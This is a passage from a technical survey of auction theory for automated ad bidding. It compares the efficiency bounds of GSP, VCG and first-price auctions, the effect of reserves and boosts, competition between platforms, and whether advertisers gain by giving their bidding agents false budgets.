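In GSP, bidding low can make sense for an advertiser. Suppose three slots bring 100 clicks, 1 click and 1 click. A higher bid might move the advertiser from the third slot to the second, where it would pay more for the same single click and have less room under its target to spend in other auctions. Under VCG, an advertiser that moves up pays extra only for the extra clicks, and never more than its bid for each.

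Now suppose A values a click at $1 and B values it at a tenth of a cent. B bids $2 and A bids almost nothing. B gets the top slot almost free and A gets the second slot, for a total value of about $1.10. The best allocation would be worth $100, but to take the top slot, A would have to pay $200 for clicks worth $100. This is the same problem as in the earlier one-impression example, except that GSP gives A a possible reason to bid low.

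The loss is smaller when lower slots bring nearly as many clicks as higher ones. If every auction has two slots and the second brings r times as many clicks as the first, Deng and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 1 + r + 1/r. This bound is 3.5 when the slots bring 200 and 100 clicks, and about 3 when they bring 200 and 199. The bound becomes very large only when the second slot brings almost no clicks, which they consider unlikely in practice.

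The 2026 paper requires each agent to use a single multiplier of at least 1, which rules out A's low bid. An agent with a single multiplier has no reason to go below 1, because bidding its true values never breaks its target. The proof again shows that total value plus revenue is at least the optimum. For each k, it compares the products that win the top k slots with those that should have won them.

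Because an advertiser's products don't set each other's prices, the proof also has to show that a product pushed out of the top slots belongs to a different advertiser from the product that replaced it. This is true because a single multiplier ranks each advertiser's products in order of value. Where products are equally valuable, the proof uses the best allocation that fits.

The full loss can occur on a single shopping page. Suppose the page has ten slots that bring one click each. Advertiser 1 has one product worth $10 a click and nine worth 1 cent, and advertiser 2 has ten products worth $1. If advertiser 1 uses a multiplier of 100, the bids for its 1-cent products tie with advertiser 2's bids at $1. If it wins the ties, it takes all ten slots and pays $10 in total for clicks worth $10.09. The best allocation gives one slot to advertiser 1's $10 product and the other nine to advertiser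 2, for a total value of $19. GSP and VCG charge the same amount here, so the loss is the same under both.

The relevant bound is 2 for a platform that runs the agents itself and gives each a single multiplier. This bound does not cover a market with outside agents that bid differently across GSP auctions.

### While agents are still learning

The proof of the bound requires only that agents always bid at least their value and that each agent's spend over the whole campaign is within its target. The multipliers of agents with return targets can therefore cycle or change chaotically, as in the previous section, and the agents will still reach at least half of the best total value. If they miss their targets by a little, the guarantee weakens by a similarly small amount.

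Agents with budgets often bid below their values, so this argument doesn't cover them. The standard budget rule helps because the rises and falls in μ roughly cancel out between one auction with μ = 0 and the next, so the agent spends about its planned amount on average. It therefore bids below its value only during periods in which it uses its budget at the planned rate, and bids its true value the rest of the time.

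This helps to explain a result that Gaitonde and others proved in 2023. As Anagnostides and colleagues describe it, if all agents use certain gradient-based rules, liquid welfare is at least half of the optimum whether or not the multipliers converge. Lucier and others strengthened the result in 2024.

These guarantees apply to total value, so an individual advertiser may still do badly. In the example with two impressions, advertiser 2 wins nothing. The guarantees are therefore consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that no efficient rule gives every bidder low regret in every market.

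Anagnostides and colleagues show that it is also hard for a platform to guide learning agents to something much better than half. For a broad class of agents that raise their multipliers after long periods with unused room in their constraints, it is NP-hard to find a sequence of multipliers that comes within a factor of about 1.22 of the best one.

### Quasi-linear bidders with budgets

*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, from September 2026, gives the corresponding bounds for profit-seeking bidders with budgets. It studies coarse correlated equilibria, in which bids can vary at random and depend on each other. In such an equilibrium, no bidder could raise its expected profit by switching to a strategy that ignores what the others are bidding and stays within its budget on average.

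Agents approach such an equilibrium if their average regret shrinks to zero, so the bounds apply to agents that have learned well.

Quasi-linear bidders need a different assumption from value maximisers. In the example where B bids $2 for an impression worth 1 cent, the earlier proof ruled out A's low bid, while this paper rules out B's high bid by requiring that a bidder's winning bids add up, on average, to no more than its liquid value. Without this condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large even with a single item.

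The condition applies to a bidder's total, so a bidder can still discourage a rival on one impression. Suppose advertiser 1 values X at $1 and Y at nothing, while advertiser 2 values only Y, at 99 cents. Advertiser 1 wins X with a tiny bid and also bids 99 cents for Y. If advertiser 2 bids nothing, advertiser 1 wins both for free. Advertiser 2 has nothing to gain by outbidding it, because winning Y would cost the full 99 cents. The total value is $1, whereas truthful bidding, which is also an equilibrium, would have produced $1.99.

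The paper proves that the worst ratio of the best possible liquid welfare to the liquid welfare achieved is exactly 2 for second-price auctions, with or without budgets. For GSP, the worst ratio is about 2.31 without budgets and 1 + e/(e − 1), or about 2.58, with them. GSP with budgets may therefore keep only about 39% of the best possible liquid welfare.

GSP looks better if each bidder settles on a fixed bid. The paper reports that Voudouris earlier found a ratio of exactly 2 for GSP with budgets in this case. Without budgets, the ratio is between 1.259 and 1.282, according to earlier results. The new paper's larger figures are therefore partly due to the wider range of outcomes it allows.

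| Auction | Bidders | Bids considered | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price or VCG | Value maximisers | None that are dominated | 2 |
| GSP | Value maximisers | One multiplier of at least 1 | 2 |
| GSP | Value maximisers | A separate bid in each auction | No limit |
| Second-price | Quasi-linear, with budgets | No overbidding on average | 2 |
| GSP | Quasi-linear, no budgets | No overbidding on average | 2.31 |
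| GSP | Quasi-linear, with budgets | No overbidding on average | 2.58 |

### Reserve prices and boosts

A platform that can predict values can make it harder for one advertiser to use its savings to displace another. *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each prediction is between γ times the true value and the true value. With γ = 0.5, for example, the platform may underestimate a value by up to half but never overestimates it.

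The platform can use these predictions as reserve prices, with a separate reserve for each advertiser and impression. Reserves can improve efficiency when bidders are value maximisers, because they reduce what these bidders save on cheap impressions and leave them less to spend on overpriced ones. In classical theory, by contrast, reserves raise revenue but usually don't improve efficiency.

Suppose every prediction in the example with two impressions is half of the true value. Advertiser 1 now pays 45 cents for the second impression, which leaves it 45 cents instead of 90 to cover a loss on the first. Advertiser 2 bids $1 for the first impression, so buying all of it would cost advertiser 1 89 cents more than it is worth. Advertiser 1 can therefore afford only 51% of the first impression. The rest goes to advertiser 2, and total value rises from $1.01 to $1.45.

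The proof of the general guarantee is short. Let a be the value that the best allocation gets from well-placed impressions, and b the value it gets from misplaced ones. Total value W is at least a. The agents pay at least γa for the well-placed impressions, because of the reserves, and at least b for the misplaced ones, so W is also at least γa + b. Hence

OPT = a + b ≤ W + (1 − γ)·a ≤ (2 − γ)·W.

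The ratio falls from 2 to 2 − γ, which is 1.5 when γ = 0.5. Revenue is also at least γ times the best possible total value.

The platform can also use its predictions to set a boost for each advertiser. It adds the boosts to the bids before ranking them, then subtracts the winner's own boost from the price. A quasi-linear bidder still does best by bidding its true value. An advertiser with a high predicted value gets a larger boost, so a rival with a low value needs a much higher bid to beat it.

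*Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* had already shown that if the platform knows the true values and boosts each bid by c times the value, the ratio is (c + 2)/(c + 1), or 1.5 when c = 1. When the platform has only imperfect predictions of the values, Balseiro and colleagues divide the predictions by 1 − γ to get the boosts, and obtain the same ratio as with reserves, 2 − γ. Using the predictions both as reserves and as boosts gives 2/(1 + γ), which is lower than either method achieves alone.

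The table applies these rules to the example, with every prediction at half of the true value.

| Rule | Advertiser 1's share of the first impression | Total value | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary second-price | 100% | $1.01 | 2 |
| Reserves | 51% | $1.45 | 1.5 |
| Boosts | 51% | $1.45 | 1.5 |
| Both | 34% | $1.60 | 1.33 |

The guarantees also hold for VCG and for any mix of value maximisers and quasi-linear bidders without budgets, so the platform doesn't have to know which type each bidder is. The agents don't have to reach an equilibrium either, as long as they avoid dominated bids and stay within their limits. Reserves even help with GSP when agents can bid differently in each auction. An agent has to bid at least γ times its value to clear its reserve, which limits the ratio to 1/γ.

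Predictions that are too high cause more trouble than predictions that are too low, because a reserve above an advertiser's value may price the advertiser out of an impression it should win. A platform can correct for this by scaling its predictions down, but it needs to know how large its overestimates can be. If its predictions range from 75% to 125% of the true value, it can divide them all by 1.25, which gives γ = 0.6.

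Balseiro and colleagues also leave open how the platform can learn the values without giving advertisers a reason to lower their bids.

Even with reserves, a platform may be unable to find the best equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that with reserves of accuracy γ, finding an equilibrium within any constant factor below 2/(1 + γ) of the best one is NP-hard. For reserves alone, this leaves a gap between 1.33 and 1.5 when γ = 0.5, because every equilibrium is within a factor of 1.5 of the optimum and the hardness result applies only below 1.33.

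### Do better predictions always help?

Better predictions always improve the guarantee, but they can make a particular market less efficient. This can happen when a reserve price limits how much the advertiser who should win an impression can bid more than it limits its rival.

Suppose three value maximisers with T = 1 compete for three impressions.

| Impression | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $2.50 | $0 | $0 |
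| Y | $0 | $10 | $7 |
| Z | $3 | $2 | $0 |

Without reserves, A gets X free and can overpay by $2.50 elsewhere. B pays C's bid of $7 for Y and can overpay by $3 elsewhere. Both overpay by these amounts on Z, where they tie at $8 and each take half. A pays $4 for a half worth $1.50 to it, and B pays $4 for a half worth $1 to it. The total value is $15, compared with a maximum of $15.50.

Now suppose the platform sets reserves at 70% of the true values. A has to pay $1.75 for X, so its room falls to 75 cents. B's reserve for Y is $7, which it already pays, so its room stays at $3. They tie at $6 for Z, and A can afford only a quarter of it. The total value falls to $14.75.

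With almost perfect predictions, the reserves leave both advertisers little room to bid above value, so A wins nearly all of Z and the total value approaches $15.50. In this market, total value is therefore lower with fairly good predictions than with none, and highest with very good ones.

### Choosing the winner partly at random

Randomisation can reduce the loss without predictions. In 2022, Mehta proposed an auction for two bidders that gives the impression to the higher bidder if its bid is well above the other's, and otherwise picks the winner at random. With well-chosen settings, the ratio is about 1.9.

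A simple version shows why this helps. Suppose the auction picks the winner by coin toss whenever neither bid is more than twice the other, and otherwise the higher bid wins. Against a rival bid of $1, a bidder loses with a bid below 50 cents, wins half the time with a bid between 50 cents and $2, and always wins with a bid above $2. By Myerson's formula, the price that keeps bidding truthful for a bidder who is certain to win is 0.5 × $0.50 + 0.5 × $2 = $1.25, compared with $1 in an ordinary second-price auction.

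In the example with two impressions, advertiser 1 can pay at most $1.01 for the first impression and advertiser 2 bids at least $1 for it, so advertiser 1 can no longer buy all of it. But the benefit of randomisation is limited, because the coin also sometimes gives an impression to the bidder who values it less when both bid their true values. If those values are $1 and 60 cents, the auction loses 20 cents of value on average.

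In 2023, Liaw and others improved the guarantee for two bidders by giving up truthfulness, lowering the ratio to about 1.8. They used a randomised first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid.

The benefit of randomisation fades when more advertisers compete for each impression. Mehta proved, as did Liaw's group, that an auction can't keep the ratio a fixed margin below 2 as the number of bidders grows if it treats all bidders alike and uses only their bids. In February 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues wrote that finding a randomised auction that beats 2 in general was still an open problem. Given the earlier proofs, such an auction would probably have to treat bidders differently or use information other than their bids.

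### How large is the loss in ordinary markets?

A ratio of 2 describes the worst possible market. A market loses half of its value only if one advertiser saves a lot on some impressions and spends nearly all of those savings on others that are worth almost nothing to it. Competition for the cheap impressions would reduce the savings and therefore the loss.

The proof also gives a tighter bound for a particular market, because the loss is at most what agents spend on misplaced impressions. If 10% of spend in a market with only return targets goes to such impressions, the ratio is at most 1.1. A platform with good predictions could estimate this share, but it would have to know which advertiser values each impression most.

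The loss also depends on how much advertisers differ. Balseiro and colleagues point out that if all advertisers draw their values independently from the same distribution, any symmetric equilibrium is efficient. The agents then have the same multiplier, so the advertiser with the highest value bids the most.

Simulations used auction data from a major search engine to include realistic differences between advertisers. Value maximisers adjusted their multipliers for 25 rounds under ordinary VCG, then for another 25 with reserves or boosts added. The table shows how much of the gap between the original welfare and the optimum each change closed, averaged over ten runs.

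| γ | Reserves | Boosts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37% | 23% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 34% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 48% | 68% |

Better predictions helped under every rule, unlike in the example with three advertisers. Reserves had little effect at first, but welfare rose as the agents lowered their multipliers towards 1. Boosts improved welfare immediately, but the agents then undid part of the gain by raising their multipliers. A short experiment on a real platform could therefore underestimate the benefit of reserves and overestimate that of boosts.

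The simulated predictions were better than you would expect from the values of γ. With γ = 0.5, they averaged 75% of the true value and varied by only about one percentage point, so they ranked the advertisers almost perfectly. Real prediction errors probably vary more between advertisers. The return targets were also artificial, and every bidder was a value maximiser.

The simulations also don't show how much value the original auctions lost, because the paper reports only the share of the gap that each change closed. Closing 63% of the gap would be a large gain if the auctions had lost 30% of the possible value, but a very small one if they had lost 1%.

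## Are first-price auctions better for automated bidders?

Google's ad exchange moved from second-price to first-price auctions in September 2019, and Twitter did the same for ads in mobile apps in 2020, according to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues. First-price auctions are now the dominant format on display ad exchanges, as Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues noted in September 2026. But GSP is common on shopping sites, and the Asian app store studied by Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili uses a second-price rule.

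Whether first-price auctions suit value maximisers depends on how their agents bid. If every agent has only a return target and uses one multiplier for all its impressions, a first-price auction loses no value. If agents can choose each bid separately, the auction can lose half the value, as a second-price auction can. Budgets can make the loss much larger.

### Why the exchanges switched

The reasons given for the switch are mostly about trust. The winner of a second-price auction has to believe the platform's report of the second-highest bid, while the winner of a first-price auction can check the price against its own bid. *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) adds that advertisers spend with more confidence when they pay what they bid. It cites Google's 2021 announcement that its AdSense service would also switch.

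In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) recommend first-price auctions for similar reasons in a newer kind of market, where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. They also point out that the format is simple to run.

These arguments apply to any kind of bidder, so they don't show whether the switch made automated bidding more efficient.

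### Agents with one multiplier and a return target

With T = 1 and one multiplier, an agent in a first-price auction cannot bid above its values without breaking its limit. Bidding exactly its values never breaks the limit, and raising a lower multiplier to 1 may win more impressions and never loses any. Every agent should therefore bid its values, whatever its rivals do, so each impression goes to the advertiser who values it most.

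The price of anarchy is the best possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* showed in 2021 that it is exactly 1 in this case. With other targets, each agent bids its value times its target T, so the impression goes to the advertiser whose target allows the highest payment. This maximises liquid welfare, and the platform collects all of it as revenue.

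In the previous section's example, advertiser 1 values the two impressions at $0.11 and $0.90, and advertiser 2 values them at $1.00 and $0. Under second-price rules, advertiser 1 gets the second impression free and uses the savings to win the first, for a total value of $1.01. Under first-price rules with one multiplier, advertiser 1 pays its full value of $0.90 for the second impression, so it has no savings to overpay for the first. Advertiser 2 wins the first impression, and the total value is $1.90, the maximum possible.

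### A unique equilibrium with budgets

First-price rules also make equilibria easier to find. Conitzer and others defined the first-price pacing equilibrium for quasi-linear bidders with budgets. Winners pay their own bids, but the other conditions are the same as in the second-price version, including that a bidder with money left over must bid its true values. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues report that this equilibrium always exists, is essentially unique, and can be computed in polynomial time by solving a convex optimisation problem. Second-price rules guarantee only that an equilibrium exists.

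First-price auctions have only one set of equilibrium multipliers. If two different sets both keep every bidder within its budget, then giving each bidder the higher of its two multipliers does too. A bidder whose multiplier comes from the first set faces rivals who bid at least as much as they did in that set, so it wins no more than before and pays the same price for whatever it still wins. The same is true of bidders whose multipliers come from the second set. There is therefore a single highest set of affordable multipliers, and this is the equilibrium. The argument fails under second-price rules because higher rival bids would raise the price of the impressions that a bidder still wins.

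Alimohammadi and colleagues extended the uniqueness result to target-CPA limits. Earlier work suggests that agents can reach a first-price equilibrium by adjusting their bids. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, Borgs and others proved in 2007 that a simple rule for budget agents converges in first-price auctions if the bids include small random changes.

However, a quasi-linear bidder with unspent budget makes no profit in this equilibrium, because it pays the full value of everything it wins, so it would prefer to use a lower multiplier. The equilibrium therefore describes agents that follow a fixed rule, such as those a platform runs itself, better than it describes bidders who choose their own multipliers to maximise profit.

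When automated bidders have no budgets, a first-price auction may have no equilibrium. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found that if one exists, the price of anarchy is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The worst-case ratio is the same even for the best equilibrium, so steering bidders towards a better equilibrium would not improve the guarantee.

### What happens when agents choose each bid separately

In a first-price auction, a value maximiser can often win more by bidding separately for each impression, as the earlier example with four impressions showed.

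Bidding separately on each impression can bring back the whole loss in the example with two impressions. Advertiser 1 can bid $0.001 for the second impression, which nobody else wants, and $1.005 for the first. It then pays $1.006 for a total value of $1.01, which is within its limit. Advertiser 2 would have to pay more than $1.005 for an impression worth $1, so it can't outbid Advertiser 1. The total value is $1.01, the same as under second-price rules.

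*Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* uses a similar example and proves that the price of anarchy is exactly 2 when all bidders are value maximisers with return targets and no budgets. Liaw and others had already proved this for bids without randomness. The proof that it can't exceed 2 starts from the fact that any agent could bid its true value for every impression. This would always meet its return target, because the agent would pay exactly what the impressions it won were worth.

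In equilibrium, each agent must therefore win at least as much value as it would by bidding truthfully. Consider the impressions that it values more than anyone else does. If its rivals bid less than its value for one of these, truthful bidding would win it, so its value counts towards what the agent must already be getting. If a rival bids more, somebody is paying at least that value for the impression. Adding this up over all agents and impressions gives

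best possible value ≤ total value + total spend ≤ 2 × total value,

where the last step holds because no agent spends more than the value it wins.

This guarantee is in one way stronger than its second-price counterpart, which holds only if agents avoid dominated bids. The first-price proof doesn't need that assumption because a winning agent has to pay its bid. The proof works whenever no agent could gain by switching to its true values.

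But bidding well is harder, because the agent also has to predict rival bids. According to the survey, an agent with a budget and a return target can keep its regret to about √m over m auctions if it sees the highest rival bid after each one. If it sees only the result of its own bid, its regret can be of order m^(2/3) or more. Ignoring constants, over a million auctions the agent would lose 1,000 impressions in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

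### Markets that mix value and profit maximisers

*Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* cites a 2020 estimate that automated bidding accounted for more than 80% of online ad traffic. If some of the remaining bidders maximise profit, the worst case gets slightly worse. The paper proves that in a mixed market without budgets, the price of anarchy is

1 + max (1 − t)/(1 + t ln t) for t between 0 and 1,

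which is about 2.188. A quasi-linear bidder bids less than its value under first-price rules, so a value maximiser can outbid it for less than the impression is worth to it. The value maximiser can then use what it saves to displace other bidders too.

The table compares the two formats. The second-price figures assume that nobody makes a dominated bid.

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
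| Value maximisers with return targets | 2 | 2 |
| Value maximisers and quasi-linear bidders | 2.188 | 2 |
| Quasi-linear bidders only | 1.16 | 1 |

The 1.16 bound applies to a single item and assumes that bidders' values are independent. Trivedi and colleagues give a general bound of 1.58 and show that it improves when bidders are closely matched. If at least two bidders always value the item at half or more of the average highest value, the auction achieves at least 82% of the best possible welfare instead of 63%.

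*Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to bidders who maximise value minus λ times payment, where λ is 0 for a pure value maximiser and 1 for a pure profit maximiser. The price of anarchy is at most 2 if no bidder's λ is above 0.79, and the bound rises to about 2.18 as the highest λ approaches 1. If all bidders are pure profit maximisers, the bound falls to 1.58, so the worst case is a mixture of bidder types.

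Their bounds also cover agents that learn with low regret and impressions that lose value in combination, for example when a second ad shown to the same person is worth less than the first. Reserve prices help about as much as they do under second-price rules. If η measures the quality of the reserves, from 0 for useless to nearly 1 for almost perfect, the ratio is 2 − η for value maximisers and e/(e − 1 + η) for profit maximisers. With η = 0.5, these ratios are 1.5 and about 1.23. The reserve results assume that a set of impressions is worth the sum of their separate values and that every impression sells.

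### Why one multiplier can fail with budgets

When automated bidders have only return targets, requiring each one to use a single bid multiplier makes a first-price auction fully efficient. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (Liaw, Mehta and Zhu, 2023) shows that the same requirement can reduce efficiency when bidders also have budgets.

Suppose ten impressions are for sale and every advertiser has T = 1. Ten small advertisers each have a budget of $100 and value every impression at $100. One large advertiser has a budget of $200 and values every impression at $10.10. The large advertiser bids its true values, wins all ten impressions and pays $101.

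A small advertiser could afford one impression at that price. But because it uses one multiplier, it bids the same amount for all ten. If it bids more than $10.10, it wins all ten and owes more than $101, which exceeds its budget. So the small advertisers win nothing, and liquid welfare is $101. Giving each of them one impression would have produced $1,000.

If the small advertisers could bid separately, any of them could bid $10.11 for a single impression. Splitting tied impressions would also solve the problem. In the first-price pacing equilibrium of this market, all ten small advertisers bid $100, each gets a tenth of every impression, and liquid welfare is $1,000. The failure therefore depends on agents having to win all or none of a group of similar impressions. This seems less likely in a large campaign, where a small increase in the multiplier usually wins only a few more impressions.

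The table gives the worst ratios that Liaw and colleagues report for n value maximisers in first-price auctions.

| Limits | Bids | Benchmark | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return targets | One multiplier | Best allocation | 1 |
| Return targets | Separate | Best allocation | 2 |
| Budgets and return targets | Separate | Best allocation of whole impressions | 2 |
| Budgets and return targets | Separate | Best allocation that can split impressions | n |
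| Budgets and return targets, no impression worth more than the bidder's budget | Separate | Best allocation that can split impressions | 2 |
| Budgets and return targets | One multiplier | Best allocation of whole impressions | n |

The ratio of n in the fourth row can arise in any auction that gives each impression to a single bidder, not just in first-price auctions. Suppose ten advertisers each have a budget of $1 and value the only impression at $10. Sharing it equally would give a liquid welfare of $10, but giving it all to one advertiser gives only $1. This can't happen if no impression is worth more to a bidder than its whole budget, which is a mild assumption for most ad campaigns.

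The assumption doesn't rescue agents with one multiplier, though. In the example with ten impressions, no small advertiser values an impression at more than its budget, and the market still loses about 90% of the possible liquid welfare. Randomising the winner can help, because a slightly higher bid then wins a slightly larger share. (For quasi-linear bidders with one multiplier and budgets that only have to hold on average, *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* gives a bound of 2.188.)

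### When the two formats give the same result

Alimohammadi and colleagues found that with two advertisers and very small impressions, first-price and second-price auctions can produce the same allocation and payments, even though their payment rules are very different.

Suppose the impressions are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. An impression at point q is worth q dollars to advertiser A and 1 − q dollars to advertiser B, and both have T = 1. By symmetry, each wins the half of the line that it values more. In a second-price auction, both agents end up with a multiplier of 3. For an impression at q = 0.6, A bids $1.80, B bids $1.20, and A pays $1.20.

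In a first-price auction with separate bids, A has no reason to bid $1.80 because it only has to keep B from winning. B is willing to pay up to three times its value, or $1.20, so A bids $1.20 and pays the same price as before. This is true of every impression, so the totals are also the same.

The equivalence requires second-price agents to bid uniformly, and first-price agents to match the highest rival bid on each impression they want. Ties must also go to the bidder that wins in equilibrium. The equivalence does not hold in general for larger, indivisible impressions.

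So if agents can predict rival bids well enough, they can turn a first-price auction back into a second-price one. The efficiency gain from first-price rules then depends on whether the platform can keep them to one multiplier. A platform can do this with its own agents, but an outside firm can bid as it likes. Even on the platform's own tools, an advertiser could get around the restriction by splitting its campaign into several with different targets, as Alimohammadi and colleagues point out. (Whether the restriction makes advertisers honest about their limits is a separate question.)

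### Simulated auctions

Worst-case ratios don't show which format does best in an ordinary market. Deng and colleagues compared first-price auctions, GSP and VCG in simulations with 100 advertisers and a million searches. For each search, up to 15 of the most relevant advertisers competed for four ad slots. The advertisers' values came from randomly generated features of the searches and advertisers, designed to make advertisers differ as they do in real markets. They ran the simulation 100 times with different settings.

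All the advertisers were value maximisers with return targets. In one version, each agent adjusted a single multiplier over 25 rounds to bring its spend into line with its target. In another, the agent grouped similar searches and chose a multiplier for each group. It estimated the value and cost of different multipliers in every group, then raised bids wherever extra value was cheapest until it reached its limit.

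In this study, welfare is total value minus the cost of annoying users with ads, and profit is revenue minus the same cost. The table gives results relative to GSP with the same kind of bidding.

| Auction | Welfare, one multiplier | Profit, one multiplier | Welfare, many multipliers | Profit, many multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | +4.6% | +4.7% | +3.9% | +2.8% |
| GSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
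| VCG | −2.6% | −2.7% | −2.3% | −3.1% |

First-price auctions did best and VCG worst on both measures, whichever way the agents bid. When agents used a single multiplier, it averaged 1.00 in first-price auctions, 2.63 in GSP and 3.66 in VCG. Lower prices leave agents more room to bid above value, so more impressions go to the wrong advertiser.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much welfare second-price rules lose in practice. If first-price auctions with one multiplier reach the optimum, as the theory predicts, VCG lost about 7% of the possible welfare and GSP about 4%. In the worst case, VCG can lose half.

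The ranking is tentative because the data are synthetic, the agents have no budgets, and they know the value of every impression exactly. Budgets make using one multiplier dangerous in first-price auctions, so leaving them out favours that format. The agents with many multipliers were also less flexible than an agent that can predict the highest rival bid for each impression. Moving to the largest number of multipliers lowered welfare in first-price auctions by about 1%, and more precise bidding might lower it further.

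### Competition between platforms

In the simulations, each advertiser's target is fixed. But many advertisers use several platforms and can move their spending if one becomes too expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues found that this flexibility can make second-price auctions more profitable than first-price auctions in their model of platform competition.

Each platform first chooses an auction format. Advertisers who maximise value subject to an overall return target then set a separate target for each platform, and the platform's agent bids for them using a single multiplier. An advertiser does best when one more sale costs the same on every platform.

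This marginal cost is higher in a first-price auction. Suppose an agent wins 100 sales by bidding $5 for each, and raising its bid to $5.10 would win ten more. In a second-price auction, the ten extra sales cost at most $5.10 each and the price of the others doesn't change. In a first-price auction, the agent pays $5.10 for all 110, so its total spend rises by $61, from $500 to $561, which is $6.10 per extra sale. In general, if V(μ) is the value won with a multiplier of μ, the marginal cost is μ in a second-price auction and μ + V(μ)/V′(μ) in a first-price auction. Advertisers therefore bid less on a first-price platform and more on its second-price rival.

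Suppose two identical platforms each sell impressions with the values from the previous example, q and 1 − q. If they choose different formats, both advertisers use a multiplier of 6/7 on the first-price platform and 24/7 on the second-price one. The table lists platform 1's revenue, then platform 2's, scaled to whole dollars.

| | Platform 2 uses second-price | Platform 2 uses first-price |
|---|---|---|
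| Platform 1 uses second-price | $84, $84 | $96, $72 |
| Platform 1 uses first-price | $72, $96 | $84, $84 |

Each platform earns $12 more under second-price rules, whatever the other platform does, so choosing second-price rules is a dominant strategy for both.

A platform's revenue is the advertisers' multiplier times the sum of the highest values under first-price rules, or times the sum of the second-highest values under second-price rules. In the example, the second-highest values add up to a third of the highest, but the multiplier is four times as high on the second-price platform, so second-price rules bring in more. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, with two advertisers and an efficient allocation under either format, second-price is dominant whenever the product of these two ratios (4/3 in the example) is above 1, and first-price is dominant whenever it is below 1. This holds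 for any number of competing platforms with the same mix of impressions, whatever their market shares.

The model also shows when platforms should do better with first-price rules. If advertisers have to use the same multiplier on every platform, they can't shift their bids away from a first-price platform, and first-price is the only equilibrium. According to the paper, Paes Leme and others reached a similar conclusion for profit maximisers in 2020, using a model motivated by display advertising. First-price rules are also better for platforms when only one advertiser can react to the change, and can be better when second-price rules misallocate many impressions. In one family of examples, the platforms' best choice shifts from second-price to first-price as this inefficiency grows.

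The model has no budgets, and its exact results mostly concern two advertisers, so it can't show what a particular platform should do. But it gives a reason to distrust short experiments. When a platform switches to first-price rules, its bidding agents adjust quickly while advertisers' targets stay the same, so revenue stays the same or rises. Advertisers may later notice that they are getting less for their money, lower their targets on that platform and spend more elsewhere. If the platform measures revenue before then, it may adopt a format that earns it less in the long run.

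## Can an advertiser gain by giving its bidding agent false limits?

A quasi-linear bidder can't gain by misstating its value in a second-price auction, but an advertiser may still gain by giving its bidding agent a false budget or return target.

An advertiser can sometimes win more by reporting a smaller budget or a stricter target than its true one. The false limit changes its agent's multiplier, which changes what rivals pay. The rivals' agents respond, and the whole market may move to a different equilibrium. The 2019 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it holds the rivals' bids fixed. However, most known examples depend on which of several equilibria the agents reach, and an advertiser would find it hard to plan such a gain.

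### How a smaller budget can win more

Alimohammadi and colleagues describe a two-stage game. Each advertiser first reports a budget or a target to its agent, and the agents then reach an equilibrium given the reported limits. Each advertiser wants as much value as possible but would rather win nothing than break its true limit.

An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible if an advertiser always does at least as well by reporting its true limits as by reporting false ones. The test is strict because every equilibrium that can follow an honest report must be at least as good for the advertiser as every equilibrium that can follow a false one.

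In a second-price auction, an advertiser can gain by giving its bidding agent false limits. In one example, advertiser 1 has a budget of $20 and advertiser 2 has a budget of $49. Both are value maximisers, and each impression goes to a single winner.

| | Impression 1 | Impression 2 | Impression 3 | Impression 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
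| Honest report: bid of advertiser 1 | $1.47 | $28 | $21 | $14 |
| Honest report: bid of advertiser 2 | $0.91 | $18.20 | $22.75 | $91 |
| False report: bid of advertiser 1 | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| False report: bid of advertiser 2 | $0.22 | $4.35 | $5.43 | $21.74 |

When both advertisers report honestly, multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91 form an equilibrium. Advertiser 1 pays $19.11 for the first two impressions, which it values at 42.1, and advertiser 2 pays $35 for the other two. Neither can afford another impression, because the third would cost advertiser 1 a further $22.75 and the second would cost advertiser 2 a further $28.

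Now suppose advertiser 1 reports a budget of $10. Multipliers of 1 and 0.217 then form an equilibrium. Advertiser 1 wins the first three impressions, which are worth 72.1 to it, for $10. Advertiser 2 wins only the fourth, for $20. It has $29 left, but the third impression would cost it $30. Advertiser 1 gets 71% more value for about half the money than when it reports its true budget.

But advertiser 1 could also win the same three impressions with honest reports, because multipliers of 1 and 0.43 form another equilibrium, in which it pays $19.78 for them. The false report helps only if honest reports would have led the agents to the other equilibrium, which is worse for advertiser 1. The auction fails the strict test because the test compares the worst outcome of honesty with the best outcome of lying.

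Lying isn't a safe way to avoid the bad equilibrium either. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that the false report can lead to only one allocation, but their proof assumes that multipliers never exceed 1, and value maximisers may use higher ones. With multipliers of 0.5 and 11, advertiser 2 wins all four impressions for $46.05. Advertiser 1 wins nothing, because even the cheapest impression would cost it $11, more than its reported budget.

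The example also relies on impressions being indivisible. If the agents could split tied impressions and had to spend their whole budgets, advertiser 1 would get a value of 26.8 with the honest report and 15.7 with the false one.

### When impressions are small

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that an advertiser can gain by giving its agent false limits in second-price auctions even when every impression is tiny, so indivisible impressions are not the only cause. A market with three large groups of identical impressions shows why. In this market, an agent can win any share of a group, and advertiser B has a budget of $10.

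| Group | Value to A | Value to B |
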